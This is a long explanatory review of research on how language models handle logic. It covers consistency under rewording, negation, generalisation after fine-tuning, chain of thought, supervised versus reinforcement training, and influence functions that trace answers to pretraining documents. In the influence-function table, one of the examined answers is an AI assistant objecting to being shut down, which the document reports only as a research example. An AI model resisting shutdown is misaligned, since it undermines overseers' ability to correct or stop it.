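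The models' answers disagreed least often, 16% of the time on average, after changes to the premises, such as reordering or repeating them. They disagreed 34% of the time after changes to the conclusion, some of which only added an obvious falsehood, such as "or five times five equals one" after "TikTok has chat features or video features". Replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols led to disagreement 33% of the time. One model correctly judged a conclusion about text summarisation to be true, then answered "Unknown" when symbols replaced the words. Lampinen and colleagues also saw scores fall when they replaced familiar names with nonsense. The models seem to use the meanings of words even when only the form of the argument matters.

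Translation errors could produce false alarms, so Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the disagreements and attributed only five to faulty translation or misread answers. However, GPT-5.4 screened the cases first and people checked only the 54 it flagged, so they may have missed other errors. The researchers also couldn't turn off random token sampling for two of the six models, including DeepSeek Reasoner, which may explain some of the disagreements.

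Unlike Gu and Chen, they report agreement and correctness separately. The results for DeepSeek Reasoner show why this matters:

| Prompt | Both answers right | Answers differ | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% | 20.7% | 29.4% |
| With a request to reason step by step | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |
| With that request and worked examples | 69.8% | 20.5% | 9.8% |

Asking the model to reason made it more accurate but less consistent. It had often given the same wrong answer to both versions of a question, and now it sometimes got one right. Someone who measured only agreement would conclude that reasoning had made the model worse.

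Models can also change their answers when a question is reworded but its logic stays the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics for 13 models. Accuracy usually changed little, but the share of questions that a model got right in one wording and wrong in another reached more than 23%. If ten answers in a hundred change from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions received at least two different answers across paraphrases. These figures are much worse than CRTBench's results for mild rewording, perhaps because small changes in wording matter more when the model is unsure of the answer.

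In *LogiConBench*, Chen et al. (2026) generate networks of linked statements, rather than just pairs of questions, and work out every combination of true and false labels that avoids contradiction. On the hardest of their three tasks, the best of 14 models gave an exactly correct answer only 34% of the time.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yes-or-no questions reveal little about how a model handles negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, therefore asked open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a good answer. When the eight models had answered the ordinary question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated question, where it was wrong, in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%.

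Few people would ask such a question, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. But Yoon and colleagues found evidence inside four open models that the "not" does have an effect, though it is often too weak. When one of these models reads "not", some attention heads attend less to the word "Spain", which weakens retrieval of "Madrid". Other parts of the network raise the probability of a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". In Gemma 3 12B, one head's attention to the words that lead to the original answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed.

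This explains two further findings. The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, because the negation had to suppress a stronger preference. They were also more likely to fail when the correct answer to the ordinary question was the same as the answer they tended to give to negated questions. For example, a model that tends to say "Paris" when asked for a city that is not a country's capital will usually be right about Spain and wrong about France. Such a model is relying on a habit that usually gives acceptable answers rather than applying a rule that excludes the capital.

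### Can fine-tuning make a model consistent?

An early attempt to train for consistency used fact-checking. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, first released in 2024, took claims from large databases and put relevant facts from the database in the prompt. If M(q) is 1 when the model accepts claim q and 0 when it rejects it, a consistent model must satisfy these rules:

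M(not q) = 1 − M(q)

M(p and q) = 1 only if M(p) = 1 and M(q) = 1

M(p or q) = 1 if M(p) = 1 or M(q) = 1, and otherwise 0

The consistency score is the share of cases in which the model obeys the relevant rule. Llama-2 7B, for example, broke the second rule when it accepted a claim about gymnastics in Brazil and at the Olympics but rejected the part about Brazil on its own. For the first rule, the researchers replaced one item in a true claim, so "not q" might be the claim that some other town is the capital of Vietnam. That claim is false, but it isn't a real negation, and the test doesn't show whether a model understands the word "not".

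A model that accepted every claim would satisfy the second and third rules perfectly, so high consistency scores on them can be misleading. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 7B correctly judged 26% of "and" claims and 75% of "or" claims from a database called NELL, while its consistency on the same claims was 71% and 95%. If true and false parts were equally common, accepting every claim would give accuracies of 25% and 75%.

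The researchers fine-tuned three small models on claims from the database Freebase, using single facts, false versions of them, and pairs joined by "and" or "or". Averaged over all models, databases and types of claim, consistency rose from 74% to 88% and accuracy from 69% to 88%. The improvement carried over to databases not used in training. On single facts from NELL, for example, Llama-2 13B's consistency rose from 76% to 93%. Instructing this model to answer "yes" only when the fact was in the prompt slightly lowered its consistency, though the researchers say prompting tended to be enough for the larger Llama-2 70B and GPT-4o.

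Some gains in consistency don't suggest better logic. On "or" claims from Freebase, Llama-2 13B's consistency rose from 73% to 97% while its accuracy rose only from 73% to 76%, which could happen if the model had started to accept nearly every claim. On "or" claims from NELL, Llama-2 7B's consistency fell from 95% to 78%. The researchers also picked the best stage of training separately for each database and type of claim, so a model's scores may not all come from the same version.

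They then tested logical forms that the training data did not contain. On Freebase claims of the form "A and (B or C)", Llama-2 13B's consistency rose from 63% to 79% and its accuracy from 53% to 82%. On "A or (B and C)", consistency rose only from 78% to 81%. The researchers state that accuracy always rose on unseen forms, but on NELL claims of the form "A and (B or C)" it fell from 42% to 38%, while consistency rose from 75% to 85%. Fine-tuning carried over to new combinations of "and" and "or", but the training data contained both words.

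Yoon and colleagues give a clearer example of how training for consistency can go wrong. After ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 97% of new questions like those in training, up from 58%. But the model had learned to give the same few alternatives. When the answer to be avoided was the model's usual alternative, it changed its answer 19% of the time, down from 34% before fine-tuning.

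They then tried a method that strengthens the change "not" already produces in the model's probabilities, more so when the model is confident of the original answer, instead of prescribing a replacement. This also gave 97% on familiar kinds of question, and raised the figure on five unseen benchmarks from 47% to 85%. The model kept most of the variety in its answers, and its average score on general tests barely changed (from 78.0% to 77.7%).

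### Are people more consistent?

Gu and Chen write that nested negation is substantially harder for models than for people, but they tested no people. Yoon and colleagues also rely on earlier psychology research when they contrast models with humans. According to several accounts, people first think of what a negated sentence denies and then use it to decide what to exclude.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday cause and effect, using short scenarios with a missing word and two options. In one scenario, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets colder. People usually chose correctly when told that the soup got colder and asked where it was, but they often chose wrongly when told where it was and asked whether it got warmer or colder. Models did the same. The two questions are not strictly equivalent,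 but they depend on the same knowledge.

Irrelevant details also affected accuracy. People reasoned more accurately about someone's position relative to a distant city than relative to a painting, although turning around changes neither. Across question categories, people's accuracy correlated closely with Gemma 4 12B's preferences (r = 0.89). People were right 71% of the time overall, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1, whose errors were less like people's.

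Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the human errors. The researchers gave 70 other people a second attempt at questions they had got wrong, mixed in with the other questions. Their accuracy on the two attempts was moderately correlated (r = 0.60), and they tended to repeat their mistakes and justify them.

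## Does fine-tuning on logic problems teach logic?

When Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned small models on claims joined by "and" or "or", the models also improved on most new combinations of the two words. To learn whether such training teaches logic, researchers need to test models on problems that differ more from the training set. They write a generator, a program that produces random problems with known answers, and train a model on its output. They then test the model on problems whose form, length or wording did not appear in the training set.

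### A shortcut that fits every training example

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a simple example of what can go wrong. A model must accept a string if it consists of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains every string of up to four digits, and only two of them qualify. The model could learn to compare the counts, or it could memorise those two strings:

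| String | In the training set? | Counting rule | Memorised list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| 0010 | Yes | Reject | Reject |
| 0011 | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| 000111 | No | Accept | Reject |

The memorised list is a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data but isn't the one the researcher intended. It may also be simpler than counting, in which case a learner biased towards simple rules will learn it instead.

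A good score on new problems from the same generator doesn't rule this out. Suppose a learner finds a rule that takes L bits to write down and fits all of n random training examples. A standard theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on further examples from the same source is at most:

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.7%. This guarantee holds whether the rule is valid or a shortcut, but only for problems from the same source as the examples.

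Researchers had already seen this pattern in the small models of 2022 and 2023. Many were relatives of BERT, whose standard versions have 110 million and 340 million parameters. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, trained models to recognise valid inferences in simplified English. The models did well but seemed to rely on superficial patterns. In *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes in wording disrupted the rules their models had learned. Pirozelli and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on one logic dataset had difficulty with others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, identified one likely shortcut. Adding a premise never makes a valid conclusion invalid, so in random problems a longer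 list of premises makes "yes" more likely to be correct.

### Problems of at most three steps

Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025), in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, repeated this kind of test with larger models and much easier problems. Every premise is either a single fact about Alice or an either-or statement. In one problem, Alice is sincere or not judgmental, she is judgmental or timid, and she is not timid. The question is whether it follows that she is sincere. The first two premises imply that she is sincere or timid, and the third rules out timid, so the conclusion follows in two steps.

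No problem needed more than three steps, and the 100,000 training problems were divided equally among those that needed zero, one, two and three. In a zero-step problem, the answer is one of the premises. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer "yes" or "no" without writing out their reasoning.

They tested the models on new problems from the same generator and on two further sets, which they made with the sampling methods of Zhang and colleagues. One method chooses the rules first ("rule priority") and the other first decides which properties are true ("label priority"). Both produce only positive facts and statements of the form "Alice is not A or Alice is B". The training set contained plenty of each, so nothing in the new sets had an unfamiliar structure. These are the results on three-step problems, where guessing would score 50%:

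| Model | Same generator | Rule priority | Label priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 98.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.4% | 93.2% | 85.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 94.4% | 90.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 90.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.4% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

Most of the fine-tuned models did considerably worse on the new sets. The best two barely changed, although Ariyani and colleagues write that all the models did considerably worse. Each figure is based on about 250 problems, so a one-point difference is only two or three answers.

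The researchers looked for the cause and found two differences from the training problems that don't affect the logic. The label-priority problems sometimes repeat a premise, and both new sets put all the single facts at the end of the list, whereas the training problems mixed them in. To test each difference, the researchers edited the problems and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. On the rule-priority set, adding ten repeated premises lowered its average score from 99.0% to 93.2%, and moving the facts to the start lowered it to 89.5%. On problems from the original generator, either change lowered the score by less than 1.5 points. Repetition and order therefore seem to lower scores most when the problems already differ from the training set in other ways.

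Rewording the problems lowered scores far more than changing the names and adjectives, which made almost no difference. The researchers replaced "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful" with "If Alice is not noisy then Alice is cheerful", which is equivalent in the logic the task uses. On three-step problems, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 97.6% to 76.0% with the original generator, and from 98.0% to 60.8% on the label-priority set. The model had learned a procedure that worked for any person and property but depended heavily on the word "or".

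Adding more variety to the training set helped only partly. After training on problems with repeated premises, the model handled repetition better, though it still lost some accuracy on the label-priority set. Training on several orders narrowed the gap between them but made the model worse on three-step label-priority problems. Ariyani and colleagues did not report training on "if" statements.

They conclude that fine-tuned models rely on shortcuts and that we should expect them to do worse on any unfamiliar kind of problem. The results on rewording support this. The table supports it less clearly, because a model that had learned only quirks of the generator would be unlikely to score 97% on two other sets. The best models more likely learned something close to a valid procedure for problems stated in one narrow way.

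OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored between 98% and 100% on every set and at every depth without any fine-tuning. Ariyani and colleagues attribute its few mistakes to the meanings of words. For example, it treated "podgy" and "overweight" as the same property, although they were unrelated in the puzzle. They acknowledge that training their own models to write out steps might have made those models more robust.

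### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) also found that small changes to a problem could easily make fine-tuned models fail, but they drew a more hopeful conclusion. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that he and Ann are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement would make Bob a knave. Bob must therefore be a knave, which means Ann told the truth and is a knight.

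The researchers measured memorisation by changing the puzzles slightly. They replaced one statement, or part of one, so that the puzzle had a different answer but was about as hard. Their score is:

memorisation = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.3. This means the model solved 30% of the puzzles only in their original form.

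An unreliable model can get a positive score without having memorised anything. If it solves any puzzle, original or changed, with probability p, and its errors are independent, its score will be p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Xie and colleagues found scores of around 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people, which is too high for this kind of unreliability to explain. Scores were also generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, which is consistent with the models having memorised some of the training puzzles.

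As Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini were fine-tuned, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of people, they memorised more but also became more accurate on new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size also generally improved accuracy on smaller and larger ones. The most impressive result came from training GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles and their answers, without any reasoning steps. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Guessing would almost never succeed, because there are 256 ways to assign roles to eight people. The fine-tuned model also solved about 90% of puzzles with four or five people.

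The formula allows memorisation and generalisation to rise together, as Xie and colleagues observed in Llama 3 8B. Suppose accuracy on the training puzzles rises from 40% to 100% while consistency rises from 20% to 50%. The memorisation score goes up from 0.32 to 0.5, even though the model can now solve changed versions of a larger share of the puzzles it gets right. A high score is therefore evidence that a model has memorised many puzzles, but not that it has learned nothing else.

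Some of their other evidence for reasoning is weaker. They trained a simple classifier on Llama 3 8B's internal activity to tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones, and it was almost perfect in the middle layers. But they tested it on the same 400 statements they had trained it on, and a classifier with thousands of inputs can separate 400 examples by chance. The classifier did much worse on the model before fine-tuning, which is stronger evidence than the near-perfect score.

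In another experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B on answers that all contained at least one mistake, and its accuracy on new puzzles still improved. They suggest that it learned from the correct parts of each answer. However, they reversed a random number of roles in each answer, from one to all of them. If every number was equally likely, an answer about five people had three of the five roles wrong on average. The model may have learned something else, such as the format of an answer. GPT-4o mini improved when at most half the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

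The models' understanding of the rules was also limited. Their accuracy dropped to nearly zero when the researchers redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, even though the reasoning stays the same apart from the swapped names. Like the models that depended on "or", these models had tied a procedure to particular words.

### Is chain of thought bound to its training data?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing out the steps doesn't solve the problem, even though a model can then apply one simple rule at a time. According to the paper, the model writes steps that resemble those in its training data, and these become unreliable once a problem differs even moderately from that data.

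One study trained small models from scratch on strings of letters, to control what they had seen. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the models learned to write out the intermediate string. They solved every new problem that used a pair of operations seen in training. When the training data contained every pair except moving the first letter to the end twice, the models got that pair right only 0.01% of the time.

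The models' written steps were often a poor guide to whether their answers were right. On the missing pair, the models wrote the correct steps and then the wrong result. In another test, models learned to apply the two operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order. They kept using the order they had learned, so every chain of steps was wrong, but every final answer was still right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

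Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Yet the models quickly learned a missing pair after fine-tuning on very few examples of it, about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for their view, since the new examples bring the training data closer to the test. The quick learning also suggests that the models already had most of what they needed.

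They support their account with a theorem. If the loss always lies between 0 and B, then with high probability:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. If no test problem could have occurred in training, as when training leaves out a pair of operations, Δ is 1. The limit is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. So the theorem leaves open whether a model will fail on new combinations.

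In a blog post, Sean Goedecke objects to drawing broad conclusions about reasoning models from such a toy example. One of his reasons is that reasoning probably requires language, and the models in this example had never learned any. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the letter problems and found similar trends. Those two models had already learned language, but the task made no use of it.

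The training data is also too narrow. It covers only two operations and three of their four pairs, which gives a model little evidence for a general rule that any operation can follow any other. Cook and colleagues' models, which were trained on 100 different programs, could run some new ones from their code alone. A fairer test of Zhao and colleagues' account would use many operations and hold out a few of the pairs.

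### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

All the fine-tuning so far has been supervised, which means that the model learns to reproduce answers someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two using Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with 11 billion parameters. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning.)

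Their tasks required following rules rather than formal logic. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards with arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computing, and these are the results under the new rules when the model received only text:

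| Task | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, problems solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped under the new rules, but only by 3.5 points in the card game. In the navigation task, most of the difference arose because the supervised model's score collapsed. A model that keeps answering "north" when the prompt asks for "left" or "right" will score almost nothing, even if it can find the route. The low score therefore shows that the model had stopped following the stated rule, but not that it was unable to find the route.

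The two methods being compared are also not independent, because reinforcement learning started from a model that had already received some supervised training. When Chu and colleagues left out this training in the card game, every attempt at reinforcement learning failed because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. Reinforcement learning also could not repair a model that had received too much supervised training.

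Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame much of the failure on the training prompts. If every prompt states the same rule, the model can fit the data while ignoring the rule, a shortcut like the memorised list. When the researchers varied the instructions during supervised training, models handled new variants. When they also included chains of thought in the training data, the models handled harder problems too and, on the researchers' benchmarks, matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning.

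Another explanation is that the supervised loss itself contains a hidden and harmful reward, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Generalization of SFT*. When the model gives a token probability p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient is −(1/p) times the gradient of p. The factor 1/p is 100 for a token with a probability of 1% and about 1 for a token with a probability near 100%, so unlikely tokens can dominate training. Wu and colleagues cancel this factor by multiplying each token's loss by its probability. They report better results than with ordinary supervised training on several difficult benchmarks, including mathematics and code.

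Researchers still disagree about how general the original finding is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long chains of thought, and that another study with a similar result used only brief training. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) treats the advantage of reinforcement learning as real in models that process images and text, and tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised training data. Both could be right if supervised training generalises badly by default but well with the right data.

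### Hiding what the model doesn't need

Varied data makes a shortcut less reliable, so the model is less likely to learn it. Yang, Li and colleagues tried removing the information the shortcut depends on. They trained two small six-layer transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. One wrote its whole calculation as a single chain of thought. The other, a recursive model, worked on each part of the calculation in a fresh context that excluded the rest of the work, and returned only that part's answer.

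With enough training data, both were nearly perfect on calculations no longer than those in training. On longer ones, the chain-of-thought model soon failed:

| Length relative to the longest training calculation | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

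A guess would be right about 10% of the time if all digits were equally common, so the chain-of-thought model ended up no better than chance.

To show that shortcuts could cause such failures, Yang, Li and colleagues deliberately added shortcuts to training data. In one training set, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer, but this link was removed in the test. The chain-of-thought model copied that value 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time, while the recursive model was right 87.3% of the time. The researchers also proved that a chain-of-thought model can represent the recursive procedure with little overhead. The model therefore failed to learn a procedure it could represent, because a simpler rule fitted the training data equally well.

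The recursive model's advantage depends on the researchers deciding in advance what information each step needs. This is easy in arithmetic, where the value of 2 + 3 doesn't depend on the surrounding expression. Similarly, one could delete repeated premises and sort the rest before giving them to Ariyani and colleagues' models. This would remove two of the shortcuts, but it wouldn't help with "if" statements, and in an ordinary argument it is often hard to tell what is irrelevant.

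### Which results apply to frontier models?

The percentages in these experiments are a poor guide to how well the strongest current systems perform. Even OpenAI's o1, from 2024, solved 86% of eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzles in Xie and colleagues' tests, and 67% of puzzles with 18 people. The best of the other untuned models solved 11% with eight. The researchers did not fine-tune o1 or o3-mini, and both reason at length before answering. Both have also learned from a far wider range of problems than any of the fine-tuned models, and these comparisons can't show whether the lengthy reasoning or the broader training matters more.

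The results are more directly relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small open model on thousands of problems in one format. It should expect excellent scores on held-out problems in that format, but the scores may be much worse when a customer words a problem differently. This is probably more likely if the model answers without writing out its reasoning. The tests on logically equivalent questions also suggest this, since GPT-5.4-mini made far fewer errors on rewritten problems when it reasoned with high effort.

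The claim that chain of thought is bound to its training data is much harder to test on frontier models, because outsiders can't see that data, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If a model solves an unusual problem, a defender of the claim can say that the training data included something similar, and if the model fails, that it didn't. Testing the claim requires measuring in advance how far a problem lies from the training data. Developers could do this by leaving certain logical forms out of a large model's training and testing it on them afterwards, although it would be difficult to remove every example of a common form such as contraposition from ordinary text.

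## Do answers rest on copied text or on procedures learned from many documents?

Developers can search their own training data for the documents that led to a model's answer. Suppose a model correctly states that the line through the points (93, 28) and (74, 47) has a slope of −1. It may have retrieved the answer from a document that contained this exact question, or it may have learned from many documents to divide the vertical difference by the horizontal one and applied that procedure to new numbers.

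Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, expect a model that retrieves answers to rely heavily on a few documents for each question. They expect one that applies a procedure to rely a little on each of many documents, and on much the same documents for every question that calls for that procedure.

### Counting one document slightly more

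The most direct way to measure a document's contribution is to remove it, train the model again and compare the outputs. That takes a new training run for every document, which, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, is usually infeasible. An influence function instead estimates, from the model that already exists, how an output would change if one training document counted slightly more. The technique comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to trace the predictions of neural networks back to their training data. The formula is:

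influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here f is the output of interest, usually the log-probability of the model's answer, and L is the loss on the document. The gradient, written ∇, lists how much a quantity changes as each weight increases. Training on the document lowers L by moving the weights in the direction −∇L.

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Its inverse converts the document's push into a change in the weights. The weights move further in directions where the loss on the other documents rises slowly. ∇f then converts the change in the weights into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive influence means that giving the document more weight in training makes the answer more likely.

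Consider a model with a single weight, the log-odds of "blue" against "grey" after "The sky is". It trains on two documents. Document A continues with "blue" and document B with "grey", so the model settles at 50% for each. At that point, ∇L is −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, H is 0.25, and ∇f for the log-probability of "blue" is 0.5. The influences are:

A: −0.5 × (1/0.25) × (−0.5) = +1

B: −0.5 × (1/0.25) × 0.5 = −1

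Each document starts with a weight of one half in the average loss. If A's weight rises by 0.01, the formula predicts that the log-probability of "blue" will rise by 0.01, and the exact figure is 0.0099. A full second copy of A adds 0.5 to its weight, so the formula predicts that "blue" will rise from 50% to 82%. Retraining would give only 67%, because two of the three documents would then contain "blue". The formula extends a straight line from the current model, so it is accurate only for small changes, such as adding one extra copy to millions of documents.

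Influence is even harder to compute for large models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of the largest would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from much smaller matrices. They also held the attention heads fixed and considered only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. Computing ∇L for every document would take as much computation as pretraining, so they searched only a sample of them.

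The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, which developers of large models don't attempt. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate instead how the finished model would change if it fitted the document slightly better while its weights and outputs stayed close to their current values. Their estimates matched this quantity about as well as those of a much slower standard method. They did not test how well this quantity predicts the effect of real retraining.

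### From shared words to shared subjects

Grosse and colleagues compared four models from Anthropic, the smallest with 810 million parameters. For most of their experiments they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each. These are some of the most influential passages for three answers:

| Answer | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant objects to being shut down | Political news containing the words "continue existing" | A novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave |
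| A sum about selling clips to friends | A legal dispute over the clips that secured a lift | Worked sums about the average number of friends |
| A search program with variables named A, B, C and D | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | The same search method in another programming language |

The passages that influenced the smallest model mostly shared words with the answer, while those that influenced the largest model shared the answer's subject or method. When the researchers translated two of the questions and answers into Korean and Turkish, the English passages that had influenced the originals had almost no effect on the translations in the smallest model, but their effect grew with model size.

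The researchers picked some of these examples because they were striking. The search program in the table ranked only third in influence for the largest model, even after they filtered out suspicious results. But they report that the two passages above it were also relevant, because both contained similar kinds of code.

To check that the method could detect copying, the researchers traced six famous passages, including the opening of *Anna Karenina*. For each one, the 100 most influential training texts all contained nearly the same words. No such matches turned up for the assistant's ordinary answers. In the largest model, few training passages had an influence above 0.1, which corresponds to making the whole answer about 11% more likely. Influence was still uneven, with the top 1% of training passages accounting for 12% to 52% of all positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model,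 depending on the question.

This is good evidence against copying from a single passage, but it doesn't rule out subtler memorisation. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, the top 100 passages often contained the answer in models of every size.

### When the phrases change places

Grosse and colleagues found that a passage's influence depended on its word order. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential passages mentioned the office before Washington. In the larger models, these passages varied considerably in wording but kept that order. When the researchers tested the pattern with artificial passages, reversing the key phrases reduced influence almost to zero.

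This matches the reversal curse in fine-tuned models, with evidence from a different method and stage of training. It also limits what we can conclude about abstraction from the cross-language results. A model may connect an English passage with a Korean question and still not connect "Washington was the first President" with a question about who the first President was.

### Trivia questions and slopes

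Ruis and colleagues applied the same method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions covered such things as the world's tallest mountain and the year a certain library opened. For the reasoning questions, the researchers asked both models to find the slope of a line, the smaller model to do arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one to solve equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured influence on the whole written response.

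They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For reasoning questions, they also counted cases in which separate documents contained the individual steps:

| Model | Answer found, factual questions | Answer found, reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The 7.4% represents two questions. Two out of 40 would be 5%, so the researchers may have left some questions out of the calculation.

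For the mountain question, the most influential document was a list of trivia that contained the same question and its answer. The influential documents for the reasoning questions were more general. A practice sheet on the order of operations was among the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. Explanations of how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a short JavaScript function that divides the difference between two y-coordinates by the difference between the x-coordinates.

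Two statistical results suggest that reasoning answers rest more on procedures learned from many documents than factual answers do. In three of four cases, a document's influence on one reasoning question strongly predicted its influence on others of the same type, which was not true of most factual questions. Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, adjusted for how much information each answer contained.

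A third result fits less well with the idea that facts come from a few documents and procedures from many. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also say the result could be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

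### Was the answer there to find?

The comparison in the table is uneven. A factual answer is usually one statement, whereas calculating a slope takes two subtractions and a division with particular numbers. Few documents contain exactly those calculations. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample outside the top 500, they found single steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a complete answer for only one. They found only three steps for all the slope and equation questions together. The answers to most of these questions may have been missing from the sample. If so, they couldn't have ranked highly however much the model relied on retrieval.

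Documents containing a single reasoning step were sometimes influential. The researchers found 43 of them for the smaller model, nine of which ranked in the top 1,000 documents, and seven for the larger model, four of which ranked that high. Among documents containing factual answers, 35 of 73 ranked in the top 1,000 for the smaller model and 15 of 17 for the larger. These counts seem to include documents found by searching the top of the ranking, so the proportions are unreliable, but they suggest that the difference between facts and reasoning steps is a matter of degree.

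Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead rely on rare documents that their sample missed. They consider this unlikely because the influential documents they did find were clearly relevant, and because it would be odd for a model to depend on rare texts to subtract and multiply small numbers. The second reason is strong for 7 − 4 but weaker for 74 − 93.

The similar influence across slope questions might also come from similar wording, since every answer begins in much the same way. To test this, the researchers used similar questions that gave the answer away, such as one that says a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for its slope. These questions mostly didn't produce the correlation. However, their answers contain no real calculation, so they can't rule out an effect of how the steps are laid out. The researchers attribute some of the correlation to layout and most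 of it to the procedure.

A model can use a procedure and still make mistakes in it. For the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), the smaller model correctly reached 19/−19. Its output then described multiplying by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", which would give +1, but its final answer was still −1. The influence scores measure what made all of this text likely, including the mistaken step.

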